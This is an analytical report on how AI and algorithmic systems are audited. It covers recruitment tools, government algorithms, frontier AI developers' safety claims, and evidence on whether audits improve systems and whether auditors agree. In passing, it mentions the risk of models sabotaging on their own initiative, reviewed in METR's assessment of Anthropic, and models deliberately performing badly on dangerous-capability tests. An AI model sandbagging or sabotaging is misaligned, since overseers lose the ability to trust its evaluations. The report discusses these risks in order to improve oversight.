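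Some of the companies' disclosures were misleading. One company had built a large database from public profiles and stated that it kept each profile for a year. But it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. A candidate could have understood the policy and still been wrong about how long the company would hold her data.

The ICO describes a recruitment database company that hired an outside organisation to test its search tool for bias, using only artificial data. The tool also let recruiters filter people in or out by inferred gender and ethnicity. A bias audit that only calculated selection rates for artificial candidates could easily miss a filter that recruiters apply afterwards.

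The ICO wanted AI providers and recruiters to explain what personal information the AI processes, the logic behind its predictions and how they use the data for training. It also wanted contracts to specify who must give candidates this information. It recognised that a detailed technical account may seem more transparent but be harder to understand. It suggested but did not require testing privacy information with users, running focus groups or surveys, or tracking whether candidates open it. Only the user tests, focus groups and surveys could show what candidates understood.

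The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, and reviewed design documents and other records. They set out to check that candidates received clear explanations they could understand, but the report doesn't describe asking any candidates. The companies rated the audits 9.0 to 9.7 out of 10 for things such as improving their understanding of privacy risks. Comparable figures for candidates would have been more informative.

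### Public audit offices

Public audit offices have an advantage in auditing government algorithms because they usually have legal rights of access and don't depend on the auditee for fees. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, looking at governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

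In a 2024 survey of 70 central government organisations, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of them were in the public register meant to inform citizens about the algorithms the government uses, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have also written joint guidance on auditing machine learning, which describes typical risks and the evidence auditors can ask for. Much of it concerns data, model development and performance, but it also covers transparency. The guidance should make audits in different countries more consistent, especially where an office has few data scientists.

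An audit of a whole system can also reveal things about individual decisions that the people affected could not discover themselves. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud. The profile gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. It selected students with a migration background disproportionately often, a pattern that a student visited by an inspector could not have seen. The government apologised in 2024.

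*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of DUO's system. It notes that auditors often have trouble getting data and that organisations don't always have to disclose audit reports. The paper gives other auditors a worked example to learn from or criticise.

A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found more basic gaps in how state agencies govern their AI. According to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, a blog post by the audit firm BABL AI, none of the agencies examined regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Only the motor vehicles department had its own AI policies, and it had exempted its facial recognition system from them. The office for the ageing wasn't sure whether the state's AI policy covered an AI companion device it provides to older people.

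The Comptroller also followed up on a 2023 audit of New York City's own AI tools. City & State (2026) reports that the city had only partly implemented the recommendations and still relied on its agencies to report which tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies disclose more or that they use more AI, and a self-reported list can't show which.

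### How the three arrangements compare

| | Local Law 144 | ICO recruitment audits | Public audit offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | Employer | The regulator does the audit | The office decides what to audit |
| Access | Results data, but seldom the vendor's model | Staff, policies and design documents, with consent | Officials and records, usually by legal right |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | One report that names no companies | Usually a report that names the agency |
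| Follow-up | New audit every year, but no duty to correct bias | Reply to every recommendation, with a further check on some companies | Later audits check progress, but recommendations are not usually binding |
| Test of what people understood | Not required | Suggested to companies | None in the audits above |

A typical New York bias audit would get a 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's 0-to-3 scale for who controls the auditor, because the employer hires and pays the audit firm. Public audit offices come closest to a 3. The ICO is as financially independent as those offices, but the companies could have refused its audits, so its access was weaker than the top grade requires.

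Public audit offices seem to have the best arrangement of the three, but they mostly audit government and can cover only a few systems at a time. The ICO's approach is probably better suited to private vendors, since one audit can improve a tool that hundreds of employers use. But the ICO doesn't publish its findings by name, so a candidate can't find out whether the company that scored her interview was the one with the circular privacy policy. New York does require publication by name, but employers decide whether they are covered, so those with the worst results can most easily avoid publishing.

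None of these audits tested what candidates or citizens had understood. The Cornell searches came closest, since they showed that people had trouble finding and recognising the documents. The Comptroller's test calls are also worth copying. By calling as a member of the public would, the auditors learned that the complaints route didn't work, which they might never have discovered from DCWP's written procedures.

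An auditor could easily test whether job seekers understand the New York reports by showing 200 of them a table that gives women an impact ratio of 0.85 and asking what the number means. Some would probably think that 85% of the women were selected, or that the tool chose 85 women for every 100 men. The ratio means that the selection rate for women was 85% of the rate for men. If 1,000 men and 200 women apply and the tool selects 40% of the men, it selects 400 men and 34% of the women, or 68.

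## Outside review of frontier AI developers' claims

Unlike a hiring tool, which does one job for employers, a general-purpose model can be part of thousands of products, including the software a bank uses to word its refusal notices. Developers of these models publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and the risks they found, and safety frameworks, which set out what they promise to do as their models become more capable. The main transparency question is whether these claims are true, and outsiders can seldom check.

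### What a frontier AI audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Under this definition, a researcher who tests the public chatbot and reads the system card is not conducting an audit, however good the tests are.

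Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a wrong impression of the risk. Suppose a system card states that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and an auditor confirms this. The statement could be correct and still leave out other risks. The company may use a version without those refusals internally, or loosen a filter a week later. The model may refuse a request in one chat but help when a program splits it into harmless-looking steps. Someone may also steal the model's weights and run it without the company's safeguards.

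According to the paper, auditing of this kind did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. Their work was voluntary, produced one-off snapshots and focused on what models can do, with little attention to how companies make safety decisions. Developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. Some system cards didn't name the evaluators, so readers couldn't ask them questions.

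Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason for some caution about their recommendations, but less of a reason to doubt their description of current practice, which is fairly unflattering to their own field.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell a three-week check from a multi-year investigation.

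| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a small amount of internal information | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, internal records, interviews across departments | Can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
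| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Can catch most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Holds even if the company is determined to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could become feasible in early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, in each case only with enough investment. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. At those two highest levels, someone other than the audited developer would have to pay.

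Most of AAL-1's weaknesses come from relying on the company's word. According to the paper, some other fields wouldn't call such work an audit. Its example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that, in three weeks of testing, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the auditor tested the system. If a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts and the auditor makes 500 attempts, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Criminals who made a million attempts would get dangerous help about 1,000 times.

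AAL-2 is the first level at which the auditor mainly relies on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This is probably the most useful step on the scale for checking whether a system card is true, because it would catch a developer that had published only its best results.

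### Two early reviews

The paper names METR's review of an Anthropic report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Three of the paper's contributors work there, so this classification is partly a judgement by METR's own staff. In the October 2025 report, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning that its models might act against people's interests on their own initiative and contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

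METR agreed with that overall conclusion but publicly disputed some of the arguments and evidence behind it. Readers can therefore see which parts of the case an outsider found weak, which they couldn't learn from a simple endorsement. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It therefore has no fee to protect by being lenient. But it still depends on developers' goodwill, because a company that dislikes one review can refuse to cooperate with the next.

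The other review concerned gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI had first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. A small group of outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method before the release. According to OpenAI's model card, they saw an early draft of the research paper and non-public details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

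The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. It added training data on fixing laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test with the current version and reported its results more fully. It also listed the three urgent recommendations it had rejected. This is unusually good evidence that an outside review had an effect, because OpenAI changed its experiments as well as its wording. But the count comes from OpenAI. The reviewers were also commenting on a method, so their work could not establish that the published results were accurate.

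OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A competitor has the skill to test a model well and little reason to flatter its developer, but it may have reasons to be unfair, or to go easy on a company that will test its models in return.

### What Illinois, California and New York require

From 2028, yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 will check whether large developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks. According to the Transparency Coalition, developers must publish a framework, follow it and update it every year. The framework must cover how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from attack and govern themselves internally. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or modified frontier model, and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The Act also sets rules for keeping and publishing the audit results.

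The developer writes the framework, within the topics the law prescribes, so it decides much of what the auditor will check. If it promises to test for help with biological weapons before every release, the auditor can look for the test and compare its date with the release date. If it promises "appropriate safeguards", the auditor has to rely on the developer's own idea of what is appropriate, like an auditor who has to apply a platform's own definition of plain language. A developer that expects an audit may also prefer to promise less. Even so, yearly checks make its promises more valuable to the public.

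California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks but not to get outside audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith, but it doesn't assign an outsider to look for them.

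In 2026 California passed two further laws, both on auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. California is regulating auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois has done the opposite. Most large US developers are based in California, so a firm that audits them under Illinois law may well have to join California's register first.

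### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
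2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord's third layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks for "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Accountants would call this a test of controls, which does not cover a developer's published claims. Suppose a developer states that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with making weapons. An auditor could satisfy the accord by confirming that the filter was on all year and that staff followed up every alert, without finding out whether it actually blocked 99% of those requests or 80%.

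The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they have settled the standards for the controls the auditors will check. The accord sets no deadline for completing the audits or publishing the findings.

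Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough investigation, and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the objection is correct. Even the Illinois Act, which is vague about auditors' qualifications, bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer.

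### Scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index needs no permission from the companies it covers. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets a point for each item it discloses well enough, such as the sources of its training data or the amount of computing power it used. If a company doesn't submit its own information, the researchers search public documents.

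The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people are using their models. The figures are hard to read as progress, but the lower average doesn't mean that every company became more secretive, since the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

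The index measures whether a developer has disclosed information, and the researchers don't inspect training data or computing records to check it. A company that reported half the energy it used to train a model would get the same point as one that reported the correct number. A developer with honest but brief documents can therefore score below one with detailed but inaccurate documents. No auditor signs a conclusion about whether the statements are true, or has access to the evidence needed to reach one.

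This isn't a criticism of the index, which isn't presented as an audit. It uses the same questions for every company and can score companies that would never agree to an audit. It could also make audits more useful. An auditor can only verify claims that somebody has made, and a company that scores 14 has given its auditor little to verify. IBM's disclosures, which scored 95, would be a good starting point for an AAL-2 audit, in which the auditor could pick 20 of the disclosed items at random and compare them with the company's records.

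### Objections and replies

A practical objection to all these schemes is that too few people can do the work. Desai divides the necessary skills between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is necessarily able to assess every part of an AI system. The White House deadlines became public on 3 December, giving six companies four weeks to finish hiring from this small pool.

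Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead auditor subcontract to specialists and creating a tiered accreditation system. Subcontracting helps an audit team cover more subjects, but it doesn't increase the number of specialists. Public institutes can do some of the work. Before some models were released, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists. They also think that giving a single body all the power over AI oversight would itself be a risk. They want private auditors under public supervision, including an inspector of auditors like the one in US accounting.

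Outside review is limited because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the things developers make claims about. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Models may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates their scores. A model may also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer may release a new version while the auditor is still writing about the old one.

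To address the last problem, the paper proposes checking each thing as often as it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major events such as releases and incidents when they happen, and use software to monitor the deployed system continuously for changes. This seems right in principle, but continuous monitoring barely exists at AAL-1, the only level that anyone had reached when the paper came out. More frequent checks also don't fix tests that measure the wrong thing. For now, auditors can probably reach more reliable conclusions when they verify facts about the past, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and published all the results.

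Companies also object that audits could expose their secrets, which is a real risk. Model weights are very valuable to thieves, and at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. The paper points out that companies share equally sensitive material when they merge, using "clean teams" whose members can see confidential documents but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could likewise work on the company's premises or on computers it has secured, provided that the company can't watch the tests and train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried protected hardware that keeps both the model and the tests private, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

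Companies have a better case for keeping model weights secret than for keeping an audit's conclusions secret. Under the paper's proposal, the board gets the full report and the public may get a redacted summary. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor much as they previously had to trust the company, so the auditor's independence matters even more. The paper suggests that auditors should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would be a considerable improvement on the disclaimers in the EU platform audits, if auditors who want to be rehired are willing to do it.

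### What ordinary users understand

None of these schemes tests whether the people who use a model understand what its developer tells them. Brundage and colleagues come closest, since they want audit reports to be clear to their readers and their four categories of risk include harm from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. According to their comparison, the California and New York laws omit that category. The named priorities in the White House accord are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.

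Most people don't need to understand how a company stops its model from helping to make a weapon, just as airline passengers don't need to understand how engineers test a wing. They only need a competent person to have checked. But developers also make claims that users act on directly, such as how often a chatbot invents facts, whether the reasoning it displays is how it reached its answer, and who can read users' conversations. A user who misunderstands one of these claims may rely on a false medical answer or type in something they would otherwise have kept private.

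Audit conclusions can mislead users too. An auditor could show 300 chatbot users the AAL-1 conclusion about cyberattacks and ask which of three statements it supports: that the system cannot help with an attack, that it is safer than other systems, or that the auditors spent three weeks looking for reliable help with an attack and did not find it. Only the last is correct. If half the users chose the first, the auditor would need to rewrite the conclusion and test it again, because the published sentence, though accurate, had misled them.

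## Whether audits improve systems and whether auditors agree

People who say that auditing works may mean that audits cause systems to improve, or that different auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same system. Either can be true without the other. A bank might rewrite its refusal notices because an audit embarrassed it, even if a second auditor would have passed them, and two auditors might agree every year about notices that never improve. There is little direct evidence on either claim, and the strongest study of what makes auditors truthful looked at factory pollution rather than AI.

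### The companies named in 2018

The best-known evidence that an AI audit led to improvement is now mostly of historical interest. In May 2017, Gender Shades tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that guessed from a photo whether a person was male or female. The photos had a fairly even mix of women and men and of darker and lighter skin. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies an anonymised version of the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies named, in February 2018.

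Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
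| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody had measured Kairos and Amazon in 2017. Amazon's gap could have been 31 points then too, or it could have been 60 and shrunk as much as the other companies' gaps. The two companies were also not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, so that audit may have influenced Kairos as well.

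Still, the audit probably caused at least part of the change. The named companies improved most on the group the audit had highlighted and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men, for whom errors were already rare. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

The improvement was also narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the Gender Shades test, counting only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. The rate in the re-audit was 17.0%.

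Gender Shades was a widely publicised behavioural test of accuracy, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a yearly audit under contract improves a company's explanations. It does suggest that publishing a simple, embarrassing number about a named company, such as "45% of applicants understood this bank's notice", can lead it to improve.

### Later re-audits

Some later fixes were less complete than they first seemed. In 2020 Google announced that it had stopped its translation tool from assigning stereotyped pronouns to professions, such as "he" for a doctor. According to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), the problem reappeared in other languages the next year. An auditor who retested only the original languages could easily have judged the fix a success.

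*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits of the platform and got significantly different findings. The researchers had to keep changing their code because TikTok kept changing. They also found that a different metric, or a stricter rule for when two results count as similar, could lead to completely different conclusions. So when an audit and a re-audit disagree, the platform may have improved, or the second team may have measured something else.

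Solarova and colleagues argue that auditors could reduce this problem by automating a fixed test and repeating it over a long period. That would also show whether a platform complied only for a while, or only for some users. But auditors have to build simulated users for each platform and adjust them for each question.

Even with a fixed test, small improvements are hard to detect. If an auditor finds that 180 of 200 sampled refusal notices give the true reason, and a year later finds 186 of 200, the gain is three percentage points with a margin of error of more than five, so the notices may not have improved. An auditor under pressure to reach a verdict might report progress anyway. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) checked audit verdicts about updated models against changes whose true size was known or could be approximated. It warns that a procedure can produce both more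 conclusive results and more errors.

The yearly transparency index of frontier developers is the closest thing to a repeated measurement of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies saw their initial scores before publication and then clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also reports that companies disclosed new information during the scoring. This is decent evidence that developers disclose more when an outsider asks specific questions and is about to publish the answers. It is much less clear whether the effect lasts, because many of the indicators changed between the two editions.

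Audits can also lead organisations to drop a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) concludes that large, targeted audits were highly effective at prompting organisations to do so. In one of its cases, legal aid organisations, outside researchers and home care nurses in Missouri estimated how a proposed algorithm would affect care for 1,200 patients. But because the study is of abandoned algorithms, it can't be used to estimate how many others stayed in use after equally critical audits.

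There is less evidence on audits that companies invite. For his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) observed for 12 months how the drug company AstraZeneca prepared for and underwent an AI audit by an outside firm. He concludes that well-designed audits help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks. He also notes that researchers had mostly treated such audits as a theoretical proposal. AstraZeneca funded the research, and a case study of one company can't show what would have happened without the audit.

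No published study seems to have measured whether users understood an AI system better after an audit than before it. The fall in negative audit opinions under the DSA doesn't fill this gap, because the auditors supplied both sets of figures.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required certain industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

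Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though the existing rules looked fairly strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for filing inaccurate reports. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the DSA.

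The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these re-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees compared with 35,000 for the least accurate.

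Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without being suspiciously low.

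Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution when the researchers assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Plant operators apparently cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

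The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Some false reporting also continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

### Ties to clients, training and experience

Auditors' ties to their clients may have smaller effects in less corrupt settings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply multinational companies, all carried out by one large auditing firm across 66 countries. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that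 factory before.

Teams also reported about one more violation per audit when their best-trained member had taken seven more of the firm's auditing courses. A graduate degree had no clear effect. More experienced teams found more violations, though with diminishing returns, and all-male teams found 6 to 7% fewer than teams that included women. These results fit the idea that AI auditors need specific practice, for instance in writing comprehension questions, and that general qualifications are a weak substitute.

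The study is observational. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, which rules out many other explanations, but nobody repeated the inspections, so they couldn't tell how many violations each team had missed. Auditors sometimes miss extremely serious violations. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as safe, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

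The number of reported violations also fell with each audit. A factory's second audit found nearly one fewer than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer. The factories may have become safer, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for. The same two explanations could apply to the DSA figures.

### What carries over to AI

The lessons about incentives probably carry over to AI audits. A platform or bank that chooses its auditor has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as a textile plant in Gujarat did, and the auditor has the same reason to oblige. The Gujarat results also make it hard to believe that rotation rules and the threat of losing a licence are enough, because the old system had both. The size of the effect for AI is a guess. Accounting firms that audit large platforms have more reputation to lose than small environmental consultancies, and they aren't selling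 audits below cost.

Gujarat's approach to measurement is harder to apply to AI audits. The legal limit for particles there was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could repeat the reading at the same chimney ten days later. "Plain and intelligible language" has no comparable unit, so if two auditors disagreed about whether a notice was clear, a regulator couldn't tell which of them had been lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) raises a similar concern about certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct, where it is often unclear what the auditor examined.

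Faithfulness is closer to pollution because a second team can repeat the first auditor's tests on the same refusals, if the bank keeps its logs and old model versions. Comprehensibility could also be re-checked, but only after someone has specified the questions, the readers and the pass mark. Until then, a regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund from Gujarat, but would have no firm basis for the re-checks or the accuracy bonus.

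A regulator would also have to punish bad results, as Gujarat's did. New York's Local Law 144, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to correct the bias an audit finds.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between auditors can look impressive when it means very little. Suppose two auditors independently judge the same 100 obligations of a platform.

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails |
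|---|---|---|
| **First auditor passes** | 70 | 15 |
| **First auditor fails** | 10 | 5 |

The two auditors agree on 75 of the 100 obligations. But the first passes 85 and the second passes 80, so they would be expected to agree on about 71 even if each had picked at random which ones to fail. The chance that both pass an obligation would be 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, and the chance that both fail it would be 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%.

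Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *CUAAudit* (2026) explains, it compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two judged independently. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.14. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these auditors agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Of the 30 obligations that at least one auditor marked as failed, both marked only five as failed.

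Kappa's correction for chance agreement is large here because failures are rare. If both auditors had passed the same 40 obligations and failed the same 35, while still disagreeing on 25, kappa would be 0.50. Platform audits are closer to the first case, where failures are rare, since only 6% of conclusions in the second DSA round were negative. Two auditors who assigned verdicts at random in that round's proportions would agree 65% of the time.

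Kappa can be imprecise in small samples. With only 100 obligations, the 95% margin of error around 0.14 is nearly ±0.3. On scales with several steps, kappa also depends on how much weight the researcher gives small disagreements. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale, agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 if every disagreement counted equally and 0.74 if small ones counted much less. Changing a single rating would have moved the 0.74 by about 0.13.

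### How far assessors have agreed

No published study seems to have had professional auditors independently judge the same real AI system against the same transparency criteria. X changed its auditor between the first two DSA audit rounds, but the platform and the audit period also changed, so comparing the two audits can't show whether the auditors agree. The closest evidence comes from researchers and lawyers who scored documents.

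For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

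Much of the disagreement came from two of the six raters, one consistently harsh and one consistently generous. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. A company that could choose between those two raters could roughly predict its result. The worst disagreement was over whether a credit-scoring system like the bank's met the article on risk management. One rater gave it 1 and the other two gave it 5.

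The raters, who included law students, saw only a short text, so experienced auditors with access to staff and systems might agree more. But the study left out Article 13, which covers transparency. Auditors could easily agree less about whether instructions are "comprehensible" than about whether a company keeps logs.

Assessors seem to disagree most when their only evidence is a written description. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two people scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of them and were within one point on all but one. They disagreed mostly on controls that were described in the documentation but left nothing concrete to inspect. For example, a company might write that it scans its software for vulnerabilities but show no evidence that the scan runs automatically before each release. One assessor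 might give credit for the statement, while the other wants to see the scan. Transparency audits rely heavily on written descriptions like these.

Narrow yes-or-no questions help auditors agree. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators and agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 judgements, with a kappa of 0.67. In the 2025 edition, agreement reached 89.4%. These are good results, but the scorers belonged to one team and had worked out the scoring rules together. They were also judging whether a company had disclosed something, which is the easiest of the four questions an auditor can ask about a notice.

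In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 online tools that tell companies whether they comply with the AI Act. They found the tools' results inconsistent and irreproducible, and warn that relying on them may create a false sense of compliance. The two annotators who rated the tools disagreed at first about whether explaining its reasoning makes a tool transparent about how it checks compliance.

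Language models can imitate a typical human assessor quite well. In the study by Marino and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. But OpenAI's o3 mini rated higher than the median human in 54% of cases and lower in under 2%, so an auditee that knew this would have a reason to want its auditor to use o3 mini.

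### When auditors agree and are wrong

Auditors could agree often and still be wrong. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors passed 93% of plants on airborne particles, although most of the plants were over the limit. Two auditors who each passed 93% of plants at random would agree about 87% of the time.

Honest auditors can also make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Some parts of a task are hard for everyone. For auditors, the hard part may be noticing that an accurate-looking list of ranking factors leaves out the most important one.

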